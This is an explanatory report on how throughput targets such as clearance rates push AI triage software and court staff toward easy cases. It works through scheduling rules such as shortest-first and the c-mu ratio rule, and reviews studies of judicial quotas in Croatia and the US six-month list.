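# How throughput targets distort AI triage in courts, agencies and other institutions

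## What is AI triage, and what is a throughput target?

AI triage is the use of software trained on past cases to sort waiting cases. The sorting determines which cases staff handle first, who handles them, and which ones nobody handles. Courts, benefit agencies, police forces and hospitals all do some triage, with or without software, because they receive more cases than their staff can deal with at once. Many of them also work under throughput targets, which are goals for how many cases they close, how fast they close them, or how many remain open. Such goals are meant to shorten waits. Someone waiting for a benefit decision may be borrowing to pay the rent, and the European Convention on Human Rights promises a hearing within a reasonable time. But an institution that earns credit for each closed case has a reason to sort cases by how easily they close, and software can do that sorting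 faster and more thoroughly than a clerk.

### An office with more appeals than hours

A hypothetical office hears appeals against benefit decisions. Each quarter, its five caseworkers have a total of 2,100 working hours and receive 1,000 appeals. Of these, 600 are late-form appeals, in which the agency stopped a payment because a form came in late. A caseworker needs about two hours to check the dates and decide each one. The other 400 are disability appeals, which depend on medical evidence and take about six hours each. Deciding all 1,000 would take about 3,600 hours, so some appeals will have to wait, and someone has to choose which.

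Indian courts make that choice by rule. Krishnan and Thomas (2025), in *Jumping the Queue*, describe model rules under which High Courts sort petitions and civil appeals into fast, normal and slow tracks, with time limits of three months, one year and two years respectively. Petitions to halt a demolition go on the fast track. Among criminal appeals, death-penalty cases come first, followed by those of prisoners without bail. Krishnan and Thomas could not tell how the drafters of the district courts' version chose its time limits. They call prioritisation a policy choice because moving one class of case forward may delay another that equally deserves a quick answer.

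Difficulty and urgency are separate, and both affect that choice. The glossary of CEPEJ (2020), the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, defines a complex case as one that may need more time than others of its kind, and a priority case as one that by its nature should finish as quickly as possible. A disability appeal from someone with no other income is both, because it needs a lot of work and has a high delay cost (the harm that each further week of waiting does to the people concerned).

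### What the office counts

A disposal is the closing of a case by any route. The definition in the UK Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2023) includes claims that the claimant withdraws or the parties settle, as well as those that a tribunal dismisses or decides at a hearing.

The total number of closed cases can rise while the mix of ways they close changes considerably. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the UK's first-tier immigration and asylum tribunal closed 17,000 appeals in April to June 2026, 30% more than a year before. Judges decided 45% of them, appellants withdrew 29%, the tribunal struck out 17% over unpaid fees, and 9% were invalid or out of time. A year earlier, decisions had made up 50% and fee strike-outs 9%. On those percentages, decided appeals grew by roughly 15% and strike-outs more than doubled.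 Withdrawals are hard to interpret, since an appellant may withdraw because the agency conceded or because the wait wore them out. The courts service does not seem to collect the data needed to tell which, according to an Administrative Justice Council working group whose report the Law Gazette covered.

CEPEJ's *Backlog reduction tool* (2024) uses "backlog" for cases still open after a set time, for instance 24 months. In ordinary speech the word means every case that has come in and not yet closed, and this report uses that sense for the invented office.

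The clearance rate is the number of cases closed in a period divided by the number received in the same period. The UK tribunal for benefit appeals received 46,000 cases in April to June 2026 and closed 31,000, a clearance rate of 67%. It had 129,000 open cases at the end of June, though the Ministry of Justice suspects an overcount of about 5,000. The US National Center for State Courts' *CourTools Measure 2* advises courts to aim for 100% or higher, since a court's backlog grows when its rate is below that level.

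Suppose the invented office receives 1,000 appeals in a quarter and closes 1,050, all of them late-form appeals. Its clearance rate is 105%, and its backlog falls by 50.

| | Late-form appeals | Disability appeals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Received | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Closed | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Open at the end | 150 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

The number of people waiting on a disability appeal has risen by two thirds, which the clearance rate of 105% doesn't show. In the following quarter the office runs short of easy work. It closes 750 late-form appeals in 1,500 hours and decides 100 disability appeals in the remaining 600. That makes 850 closures and a clearance rate of 85%. Anyone comparing the two quarters by clearance rate alone would think the office had got worse, even though it had started deciding disability appeals again.

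It helps to split the clearance rate by type of case. For the first quarter, the rate is 175% for late-form appeals and 0% for disability appeals. A sample table in the National Center for State Courts' *Clearance Rates* shows a milder version of the same pattern. An appeal court clears 76% of its cases overall, but only 40% of appeals from administrative agencies and 88 to 90% of everything else. CEPEJ also recommends checking the age of open cases. If their average age is rising while the clearance rate is above 100%, judges are closing the newer cases and leaving the older ones. Neither check is complete. Disability appeals differ from one another, so a table by type will not reveal a caseworker who always picks the thin files.

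### From the case file to the caseworker

Justice systems already use a fair amount of AI triage software. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a copy of CEPEJ's register as it stood on 19 February, lists 43 systems for triage, allocation and workflow, though some only fill in forms. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) describes part of these systems' work as assigning priorities to find "the most effective order" for dealing with tasks or people, but doesn't specify what the order should be effective at.

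A triage system starts with the case file. In the invented office, the file records the type of benefit, the date of the disputed decision, the number of pages of evidence, and whether the appellant has a representative. It does not record how much money the appellant has left, so no later step can take that into account.

A model makes a prediction from the file. The model is a formula that developers fit to several thousand closed appeals, each with a recorded outcome called the training label. They adjust the formula until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. If the label is "closed within 30 days", the output for a new appeal is an estimated probability of closing within 30 days. It might be 0.92 for a late-form appeal and 0.08 for a disability appeal with 200 pages of medical notes.

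The office then turns the prediction into a score, often by writing the same number out of 100 and perhaps adding points for each week of waiting. Unlike the prediction, which can be right or wrong, the score reflects the office's preference about which cases to handle first. The 0.08 only estimates how likely an appeal is to close quickly, so the office still has to decide whether slow appeals should go first or last.

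The institution then either applies a cut-off to the scores or ranks the appeals by score. If the cut-off is 70, appeals that score higher go into a fast lane and the rest join the ordinary queue. If the appeals are ranked, caseworkers start at the top of the list and work down until their hours run out, which creates a cut-off that nobody chose. An appeal near the bottom can stay below that cut-off indefinitely as new appeals arrive and take higher places.

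Finally, a person acts on the result. A caseworker opens the file at the top of the list and decides the case or requests more evidence, or skips that file and opens the next one.

AI triage doesn't have to favour easy cases. According to the Law Gazette, the Administrative Justice Council's working group envisaged using AI to check whether an appeal is eligible, flag missing evidence and suggest the right kind of hearing. These uses would help a disability appeal with a missing medical report as much as any other.

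### Where a target can enter

A throughput target can get into such a system at four places.

1. What the model learns to predict. With the label "closed within 30 days", the software finds appeals that are easy to close. With the label "appeal succeeded", the same method and the same files would yield appeals where the agency probably made a mistake.
2. Where the cut-off lies. A manager who needs 1,050 closures can move the cut-off until the fast lane holds that many appeals, and leave the ordinary queue to whoever has time.
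3. How the office ranks the cases. An accurate forecast of how quickly each appeal will close can serve to put the quick ones first or the slow ones first, or can count for little beside urgency.
4. How managers judge the staff. If appraisals count closures, a caseworker gets three times as much credit per hour from late-form appeals as from disability appeals, and has a reason to skip down the list whatever order it is in.

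Pressure on staff can distort the outcome even when the software contains no trace of a target, so an audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong. The software can also contain a target that nobody wrote down. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which CEPEJ quotes, defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". At the invented office, choosing the closing date as the training label is enough to make the model favour easy cases, even if someone chose it only because the database had a column for it.

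### Goodhart's law

CEPEJ uses the clearance rate in two ways in the same document. First it is an instrument for finding out which courts, departments and individual judges are falling behind. Later it becomes a goal. The sample targets are a clearance rate above 100%, a 20% cut each year in the number of overdue cases, and a disposition time below 300 days. Disposition time is the number of open cases divided by the number closed in a year, times 365, and it estimates how long the open cases would take to clear at the current pace. (For the UK benefit tribunal, the figures for April to June 2026 give about 380 days.)

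An institution can use the same number to observe work or to reward it, but rewards give the people who produce the number a stake in it. For example, when judges turn to their oldest cases, the average duration of the cases they close goes up. CEPEJ advises reading that rise as a good sign, but a judge whose promotion depends on a falling average has an incentive to leave the old cases alone.

The general form of this problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1975), in *Problems of monetary management*, concluded that an observed statistical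 pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*.

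Goodhart's law is too strong as a law, since many measures stay useful under some pressure, and it is more useful to ask how the damage happens. A measure of this kind is a proxy, something countable that stands in for what people want. The number of closed appeals, for example, stands in for the number of appellants who got a sound answer in good time. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a proxy can diverge from its goal. In the simplest, the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, so selecting the cases with the highest M partly selects for error. If the goal and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a case that scores 20 points above average on M will typically be only 10 points above average on the goal. This gap appears even when nobody cheats, and more conscientious staff would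 not close it.

Other distortions involve people who respond to the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call these "cobra effects", after a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They distinguish between agents who only select from what already exists and agents who interfere with whatever produces the number.

For an institution with a queue, that is roughly the difference between easy-case selection and metric capture. Easy-case selection, also called cherry-picking or cream-skimming, means choosing cases because they are quick to close. The 1,050 late-form appeals were chosen this way, though each was a real appeal and received a real decision. Metric capture means that the people being judged control the measure itself and can improve it without serving its purpose. In the invented office, a caseworker might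 record an unanswered letter as a withdrawal, or close an appeal and reopen it under a new number.

One way to tell easy-case selection from metric capture is to have an outsider recount the closures under fixed definitions. If there was metric capture, the recount will be lower than the reported total, whereas easy-case selection distorts only the mix of cases. The distinction is less clear in practice, because counting rules can inflate a total without anyone acting in bad faith. Under CEPEJ's rules, a case that a higher court sends back counts as a new one, so a court that decides a case badly and then has to decide it again records two disposals.

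The people who set a target also cannot always be trusted to police it. Goodhart points out in *Goodhart's law* that authorities want to show that they have met their targets, and may hold back when they notice manipulation so that they can claim success.

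## Why does counting closed cases favour easy ones?

An office can come to favour easy cases even if no one intends it or cuts corners. Suppose an appeals office has 100 staff hours a week and starts the week with 80 appeals waiting. Sixty are easy and take one hour each, and the other twenty are hard and take ten hours each. Each week of delay does 1 unit of harm in an easy appeal, perhaps because the appellant is waiting for a small correction, and 30 units in a hard one, because the appellant has no income until someone decides it. The appeals need 260 hours of work in all, so more than half of that work will have to wait beyond the first week.

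If staff take the shortest appeals first, they close the 60 easy ones and use the remaining 40 hours to close four hard ones. If they start with the hard appeals, they close only ten appeals that week.

| After one week | Shortest first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy appeals closed | 60 | 0 |
| Hard appeals closed | 4 | 10 |
| All appeals closed | 64 | 10 |
| Weekly delay cost relieved | 180 | 300 |
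| Appeals still open | 16 | 70 |
| Hours of work still open | 160 | 160 |
| Weekly delay cost still running | 480 | 360 |

A manager with a target for disposals or for the number of open cases would choose the order in the first column, but the second order relieves two thirds more delay cost in the same hours. Ten hours of work can close ten easy cases, which relieves 10 units of delay cost, or one hard case, which relieves 30. A count of closures doesn't include delay cost, so it would favour the same order whether a hard appeal's delay cost were 3 units or 3,000.

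### The lowest average wait

Taking the shortest cases first increases the number closed in a given period and also gives the lowest possible average wait. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020) call this the shortest-processing-time rule in the unfinished textbook *Elements of Scheduling*.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose one team works through n cases in order, and the cases take p₁, p₂, … pₙ hours. The first appellant waits p₁ hours for a decision, the second waits p₁ + p₂, and the last waits for all the hours together. The sum of everyone's waits is

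n·p₁ + (n − 1)·p₂ + … + 2·pₙ₋₁ + pₙ.

When a team handles n cases one at a time, the hours spent on the first case count n times toward the total wait, because all n people wait through them, and the hours spent on the last case count only once. The total is therefore smallest when the team works from the shortest case to the longest. If three appeals take 1, 1 and 10 hours, handling the short ones first gives waits of 1, 2 and 12 hours, an average of 5. Handling the long one first gives waits of 10, 11 and 12 hours, an average of 11.

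If the office works through all 80 appeals and no new ones arrive, the average wait is 64 staff hours (about two thirds of a week) with the shortest appeals first and 199 (about two weeks) with the hard ones first. Taking the shortest first cuts the average wait for people with easy appeals from 231 hours to 31, but raises it for people with hard appeals from 105 hours to 165.

The proof assumes that staff know how long each case will take and that every case is there at the start. The rule also minimises the average with several equally fast workers, if each takes the shortest remaining case whenever they are free. Cho, Shmoys and Henderson (2023) give a new proof of this old result in *SPT optimality (mostly) via linear programming*.

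*A Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time Discipline* (Schrage, 1968) bears even more directly on backlog targets. It shows that when new jobs keep joining a queue, always working on the job nearest to completion keeps the number of open jobs as low as possible at every moment, compared with any other order in which the worker is never idle while work is waiting. The table illustrates why. Both orders leave 160 hours of work at the end of the week, because the staff worked 100 hours either way. Shortest-first leaves that work in 16 thick files, while hard-first spreads it over 70 files, most of them thin.

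Schrage's rule requires the worker to drop a job whenever a shorter one comes in, which few offices would want. Gromoll and Keutel (2010), in *Invariance of Fluid Limits for the Shortest Remaining Processing Time*, showed that in large systems, a worker who picks the shortest job and then finishes it keeps the queue about as short. So if a manager's only instruction is to keep the number of open cases down, picking the easiest case next is the mathematically correct way to follow it.

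### Hard cases that staff never reach

In the first week the shortest-first office decided four hard appeals because it ran out of easy ones. But if 100 new easy appeals arrive every Monday, they take up all 100 hours of staff time. The office starts each week with 160 easy appeals, closes 100 of them, and ends with 60 easy and 20 hard appeals open, as many as it had before Monday's arrivals. After a year it has closed 5,200 appeals and hasn't opened any of the 20 hard ones.

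Compare an office that clears the hard appeals first and then turns to the easy ones:

| At the end of | Shortest first: open appeals | Weekly delay cost | Clearance rate | Hard first: open appeals | Weekly delay cost | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 660 | 100% | 170 | 460 | 10% |
| Week 2 | 80 | 660 | 100% | 260 | 260 | 10% |
| Week 3 and after | 80 | 660 | 100% | 260 | 260 | 100% |

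From the third week on, the hard-first office has more than three times as many open appeals as the other office, but delays there do well under half as much harm. Its backlog will look worse until it has spare hours. The office also has a real disadvantage, because a new easy appeal waits about three weeks for a decision there, compared with about one week in the other office. Whether that longer wait is justified depends on how much harm the delays do. The backlog figures of 80 and 260 don't help to judge this, because a person without income and a person with a misspelt name each count as one case in them.

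A little slack helps the hard cases less than one might expect. If 95 easy appeals arrive each week instead of 100, the shortest-first office needs twelve weeks to clear its 60 old easy appeals. It then has five hours a week for hard appeals, enough to close one every two weeks, and it closes the last of the twenty at the end of the year. If a new hard appeal also arrives every two weeks, the number of hard appeals never falls.

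Gromoll and Keutel find the same split in a more general model. They track what they call the frontier, the length of the longest job the worker has started so far in an unbroken stretch of work. New jobs shorter than the frontier get through almost at once, while longer ones wait orders of magnitude longer. They note that some jobs may never start if more work comes in than the worker can do. In the office with 100 new easy appeals a week, the frontier stays at one hour.

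Staff can easily miss this permanent postponement. A caseworker who picks up a one-hour appeal delays each person with a hard appeal by only an hour, and gives someone else an answer that morning. Each such choice is defensible on its own, but the harm comes from repeating it 5,200 times a year.

### Ranking by delay cost per hour

If some people lose more by waiting than others, an institution should minimise the total harm from delay rather than the average wait. W. E. Smith showed how to do this in the 1950s. The worker divides the harm a given delay does in each case by the hours of work the case needs, then takes the case with the highest ratio first. An easy appeal scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and a hard one scores 30 ÷ 10 = 3, so the hard ones go first. If a given delay harms everyone equally, Smith's method is the same as the shortest-processing-time rule.

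Lenstra and Shmoys prove the ratio rule by swapping neighbours. Take one easy and one hard appeal next to each other in the queue. If the easy one goes first, the hard appellant waits one extra hour, at 30 units a week. If the hard one goes first, the easy appellant waits ten extra hours, at 1 unit a week. Nobody else's wait changes. Since 30 × 1 is more than 1 × 10, the hard appeal should go first. Any order that breaks the ratio rule has at least one pair of neighbours that the worker could swap to reduce the total weighted wait, so no such order can be the best.

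By the same comparison, a hard appeal should go first once delaying it does more than 10 units of harm a week, ten times the harm of delaying an easy one, because it takes ten times as long. At 8 units, the shortest-first order would be right by both measures. At 30 units, the total harm from delay across all 80 appeals is 768 units with the hard ones first and 1,008 with the easy ones first.

In queueing theory the ratio rule goes by the name of the c-mu rule. The letter c stands for the delay cost, and the Greek letter mu (μ) for the rate at which a worker completes cases of that type, which is 1 divided by the average hours. Multiplying by μ is the same as dividing by hours. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, set out conditions under which the rule is the best possible for a queue that new cases keep joining:

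- There is a single server, for instance one team that works on one case at a time.
- Cases arrive at random, at a steady average rate for each type.
- The time a case takes varies randomly around the average for its type, and the work already done on it is no guide to how much is left.
- Staff can put a case down for a more urgent one and pick it up later without losing anything.
- The delay cost of each type is constant, so that the fiftieth week of waiting does as much harm as the first.

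Few offices meet all of these conditions. With several caseworkers, the ratio is only a rule of thumb. Cho and colleagues point out that finding the best weighted order is then NP-hard, which means no known method is sure to find it quickly when there are many cases.

The condition that every week of delay does equal harm is the least realistic one for people waiting on a benefit. Someone with six weeks of savings loses little in the first six weeks and a lot in the seventh. In 1995 the operations researcher Jan Van Mieghem proposed a generalised c-mu rule, which uses the rate at which delay is causing harm at the case's present age. It does very well in large systems working close to capacity, but Li and colleagues show that it can do very badly elsewhere. Suppose an appellant faces eviction in three weeks and loses nothing before then. The generalised rule gives the case a score of zero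 and moves it up only on the day of the eviction. In their simulations, moving such cases up before the deadline substantially reduced the total harm from delay.

Their own rule scores a case by its likely delay cost at a later time, which is further off when the system is busier. If staff working only on one type of case could close ten a week and eight arrive, the rule uses the likely cost an average of half a week ahead. If nine and a half arrive, the average is two weeks. This rule is also a heuristic, and nobody has found the best possible order for handling cases whose delay costs rise with age.

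The plain c-mu rule can also postpone cases permanently. If ten new hard appeals arrived every week, the rule would assign all 100 hours to them, and the sixty people with easy appeals would wait for ever. That is the correct result if each extra week of waiting does the same amount of harm, which is a good reason to doubt that the harm stays constant.

The ranking also requires the office to know each case's type. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows that when software guesses the type, treating the guess as the truth leads to the wrong order, because the harm of waiting depends on what the case really is. Suppose one in ten of the appeals that the software labels easy is really hard. An appeal from that pile has an expected harm from waiting of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 and needs an expected 1.9 hours, so its ratio of harm to hours is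 about 2, not 1. A third type of appeal with a ratio of 1.5 should therefore go behind that pile, but ranking by the labels alone would put it in front. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng correct the ranking with a table of how often the software mistakes each type for each other type.

In practice, the largest obstacle may be estimating the harm from delay, since case files rarely record it. The 30 units used here are invented, but a rough estimate can be enough, because the order changes only if the true figure is below 10.

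### Credit per hour

Many institutions use case weights to give more credit for hard cases. This removes the advantage of easy cases only if the weights rise as fast as the hours required. Suppose the office gives 1 point for an easy appeal and 6 points for a hard one, but the hard appeal takes ten times as long. A caseworker with ten hours can earn 10 points from easy appeals or 6 from a hard one. If the office works shortest-first for a week, it closes 60 easy appeals and 4 hard ones and earns 84 points. If it spends the week on hard appeals, it closes 10 and earns 60 points.

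Staff gain more by closing easy cases, which earn 1 point an hour, than hard appeals, which earn 0.6. Raising the weight of a hard appeal to 8 or 9 points would narrow the gap, but easy cases would still earn more. At 10 points, both would earn 1 point an hour, and the target would give staff no reason to prefer the hard appeals, even though those have the higher delay cost per hour.

A weight that is right on average can still fail, because hard appeals are not all equally hard. Suppose half take 5 hours and half take 15. The average is still 10, so the office awards 10 points for each.

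| Type of appeal | Hours | Points | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, thin file | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Hard, thick file | 15 | 10 | 0.7 |

A caseworker who can tell thin files from thick ones does best by taking the thin hard appeals first, then the easy ones, and the thick hard appeals last. Selection now happens among the hard appeals instead of between hard and easy ones. Finer weights help, but caseworkers can still favour the quicker cases within each smaller group. Crediting the hours each case actually took would avoid this, but it would reward slow work. Evidence of how caseworkers behave, beyond this arithmetic, is needed to know whether they actually respond to these differences.

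### Work that nobody measures

Closed appeals also differ in quality, which this section has ignored so far. A caseworker decides how carefully to read the medical notes and how clearly to explain the result, and a count of closures measures neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and writing and drill what the tests covered.

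In the model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks and gets more tired as the total rises. A reward for one task therefore makes the worker try harder, but also draws attention away from the other tasks. If all the tasks are equally tiring, the worker gives attention to whichever one offers the highest reward for a little more of it. The caseworker who compares 1 point an hour with 0.6 follows the same logic.

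For two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂·k.

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, such as closing cases, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, such as care. The worker gives up k units of care for each extra unit of effort on closing. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and each extra hour of closing takes 0.6 hours away from care, then B₁ − B₂k = 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. A reward for closing would then do more harm than good, even though closing cases is valuable and the office can count closures perfectly.

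Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is the best contract if the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task and workers will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Workers paid this way don't mind how they divide their time, so they will follow instructions. If they get any reward for the measured task, they put all their attention into it, and the work becomes worthless. This could explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a penalty for lateness, although delays are common and miserable, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a rival explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that a penalty clause would be void anyway.

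*Nudges for Judges* (2021), a study of a US reporting rule, applies the argument to courts. It models a federal judge who can spend effort on speed, for example by holding a conference before trial, or on fairness, for example by giving the parties more time to gather evidence. Those who decide on promotions can see how long the judge takes to decide motions, but fairness is hard to observe without an appeal, which is costly and can itself be wrongly decided. If effort on one makes effort on the other harder, a stronger reward for speed leads the judge to put more effort into speed and less into fairness.

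Much of the argument depends on that "if". When the two kinds of effort support each other, k is negative and the reward for the measured task should go up. For example, a caseworker who masters the disability rules in order to work faster may also make fewer mistakes. For k to be negative, doing one task must make the other less tiring. A decision being more valuable when it is both quick and sound is not enough.

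The problem also shrinks when someone checks quality. Factories that pay by the piece often inspect the pieces, and an appeals office could have a senior colleague reread a random sample of decisions. Another remedy is to divide the work by how easily it can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. The office could set a closure target for a team that handles only one-hour appeals and set none for the team that handles ten-hour appeals. The target would then no longer draw staff away from hard appeals, provided that managers don't move people between the teams when closures fall short. But this wouldn't make staff take more care within a single appeal, because the speed and quality of a decision can't be assigned to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom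 accept that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks.

The result on fixed wages also depends on workers who will do a reasonable amount without a reward. Many judges and caseworkers seem to fit that description, but where staff do very little unless someone counts it, the drop in closed cases from removing the target could outweigh the gain in care.

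## What have performance targets done to the speed and quality of court decisions?

Court records show when a judge closed a case, and often whether anyone appealed and how the appeal court ruled. Researchers have used these records to study whether judges under a target work faster and whether their decisions get worse. The targets range from a quota in Croatia, where judges who miss it can lose their jobs, to a published list in the US that carries no penalty. Courts rarely assign targets to judges at random, so most of the evidence comes from comparing cases in which a deadline was close with cases in which it was not.

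### Croatia's monthly checks

Croatian judges have had quotas since the early 2000s. The Ministry of Justice assigns points to each type of case, with more for complex ones, and sets the total a judge must earn in a year. For a civil judge in a municipal court, that total equals about 165 standard cases. The president of each court checks progress every month. Judges who fall behind get a written warning, and those who repeatedly earn less than 80% of the quota can lose their posts. Judges who exceed the quota improve their chances of promotion.

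*Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, by Chen and Nagarathinam, covers about 4.1 million civil and commercial suits that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. On the last day of a typical month, judges closed roughly twice as many cases as on an average day, and on the day before, about 60% more. The surge appeared every year and at every level of court in the data. It is strong evidence that judges respond to checks on their quotas, but it doesn't show that they close more cases over the year. A judge who signs a judgment on 31 May instead of 3 June adds to the surge without changing the yearly total. All the judges worked under quotas throughout the period, so the study can't compare them with judges who had none.

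Chen and Nagarathinam assessed quality by comparing decisions from the last ten days of each month with earlier ones. The late decisions came sooner after the final hearing, and parties appealed them about 9% more often. Since parties appealed only about 4.3% of all decisions, that amounts to four more appeals per 1,000 decisions. If a third of the decisions fell in those ten days, the difference would add up to about 5,400 extra appeals over the seven years. The true effect of haste could be larger, because the ten-day window includes many days before the surge.

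Judges choose which cases to close before a check, so the cases decided late may differ from the others. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that this would make the effect of haste look smaller than it is. A judge who needs points in a hurry will pick easy cases, which parties appeal less often. If late decisions include more easy cases and are still appealed more often, haste must have raised the appeal rate by more than 9%. They also consider whether judges save hard cases for the end of the month. If judges did, the time between the last hearing and the decision should be longer for late decisions, but it is shorter.

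The argument depends on what makes a case easy to close. Croatian judges usually have a stock of cases that need only a written opinion or a final revision. These cases are quick to close, but the parties have often fought them to the end, and the loser has more reason to appeal than someone who agreed to a settlement. If judges turn to these cases late in the month, the appeal rate will rise even if every judgment is as good as it would have been earlier in the month. Chen and Nagarathinam list the type of case and the sum claimed among their controls, but not whether the case ended in a judgment, a settlement or a dismissal. In their table of appeal results, they add controls only for the calendar, and a result that stays stable when they add the weekday or the month is little evidence that the cases are alike. More reassuringly, they report that the difference persists when they compare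 decisions by the same judge.

They matched about a million suits to the accounts of defendant firms and compared each firm's average profit before and after the ruling. Profits stayed about flat at firms with late-month rulings but rose by roughly half at firms with earlier rulings. This left profits at the late-month firms about a third lower relative to the others.

Hasty judging seems unlikely to have caused this fall in profits. Only four more rulings in 1,000 led to an appeal, so even if each of those appeals had wiped out an average firm's profit, average profit would have fallen by only 0.4%. Nearly all the damage would have to come from rulings that nobody appealed, yet a firm that loses a third of its profit to a bad ruling has a strong reason to appeal. Haste should also produce mistakes in both directions, including some in defendants' favor.

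The way the study measures profit may explain part of the gap. It uses the logarithm of profit plus one, which is very sensitive to firms whose profit drops to zero. A profit of 10,000 becomes about 9.2, and a profit of zero becomes 0. If about four firms in a hundred went from 10,000 to nothing and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by nearly as much as Chen and Nagarathinam report. They also don't explain how they treated firms with losses, which have no logarithm. There may still be a real difference between the groups, because their profits had moved alike in the year before the rulings and the gap was wider for rulings that led to an appeal. But a third of a firm's profit is not a usable estimate of what a rushed ruling costs.

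### The US six-month list

US federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so court managers have little to threaten or reward them with. A 1990 law relies on embarrassment instead. It requires the courts' administrative office to publish a report twice a year listing each judge's motions that have waited more than six months, with the case names, according to *Adverse Publicity*, a law review article on the rule. The report also covers civil cases open for more than three years, and the purpose is to reduce cost and delay, according to the US courts' page *Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 (CJRA)*. One judge called it a "report of shame". *Nudges for Judges* modelled the choice between speed and fairness that this rule creates.

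The list comes out every 31 March and 30 September, and a motion's six months begin 30 days after it is filed. To keep a motion filed on 29 August 2011 off the list, a judge had until 31 March 2012 to decide it, about seven months. For a motion filed two days later, the judge had until 30 September 2012, about thirteen months. Judges and their staff know this. Colorado Politics (2023) quotes Magistrate Judge N. Reid Neureiter explaining that a motion filed in May can't reach the list until the following March, and that a law clerk may take this as permission to leave it for months.

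*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) used the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. Judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each list's deadline. On average, the list shortened the time to decide a motion by 10 to 30 days, but motions with the most distant deadlines took longer than they would have without it.

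The law professor Suja Thomas gives more detail in a Jotwell review of the 2018 draft. The sample contained almost 800 motions from August and September 2011. Of the motions that missed the March deadline, judges decided about a fifth in the last three weeks before the September one. This timing makes sense for a judge who wants to avoid the list, because once a motion has appeared on it, further delay brings no new embarrassment until the next list. The three-year threshold for whole cases had no effect on speed, probably because judges already close most cases sooner than that.

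In the draft, appeal courts were also 40% more likely to send back cases that judges had closed in list weeks, and rulings near the deadline were 18% more likely to favour defendants. In the published article, the three researchers call their evidence of more errors "suggestive". That seems right, because judges may put off difficult cases until a deadline forces them to act, and appeal courts may send difficult cases back more often regardless of when a judge decides them.

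Comparing motions by filing date rather than decision date avoids much of this problem. A motion filed in late August and one filed in early September should be about equally hard, but their deadlines are six months apart. For a doctoral thesis, Petkun (2020) collected nearly 500,000 motions, close to every summary judgment motion in federal civil cases from 2004 to 2014. Petkun (2026) reports in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* that judges resolved the matters most exposed to the list about 14% faster than those least exposed. Younger, female and non-white judges responded more strongly.

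In the appendix to the October 2025 draft of *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*, Petkun estimates that six more months before the deadline added about 0.8 months to an average decision time of 5.4 months, so judges used only a small part of the extra time. Petkun repeated the test with false deadlines one or two months away from the real ones. Three of these four tests showed no clear effect, and the fourth showed a small one in the opposite direction. The result is less certain for motions with no recorded decision date. When Petkun used the date the whole case closed instead, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 months, and most were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

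The 14% compares short deadlines with long ones, so it doesn't measure how much time the list saves overall. To estimate that, Petkun needed to know how long judges would take without the list. The appendix uses motions with about thirteen months to run, assuming that such a distant deadline hardly affects a judge until it gets close. Petkun fitted a smooth curve to the decision times for these motions, leaving out the period around the deadline, and compared the curve with what judges actually did.

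| Days from filing to the list deadline | Estimated time saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 215 | 14% | 9% to 18% |
| 250 | 11% | 6% to 15% |
| 285 | 3% | −2% to 8% |
| 320 | 2% | −3% to 7% |
| 355 | 1% | −5% to 6% |
| 390 | 1% | −4% to 6% |

About three quarters of the days saved across these six groups come from motions with deadlines of seven or eight months. Across all motions, the saving is about 4%, or roughly a week per motion, and the interval runs from a 9% saving to a 1% increase in time. The estimate may be too low. Some judges seem to hurry at seven months even when they have thirteen, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules, and this speeds up the comparison group too.

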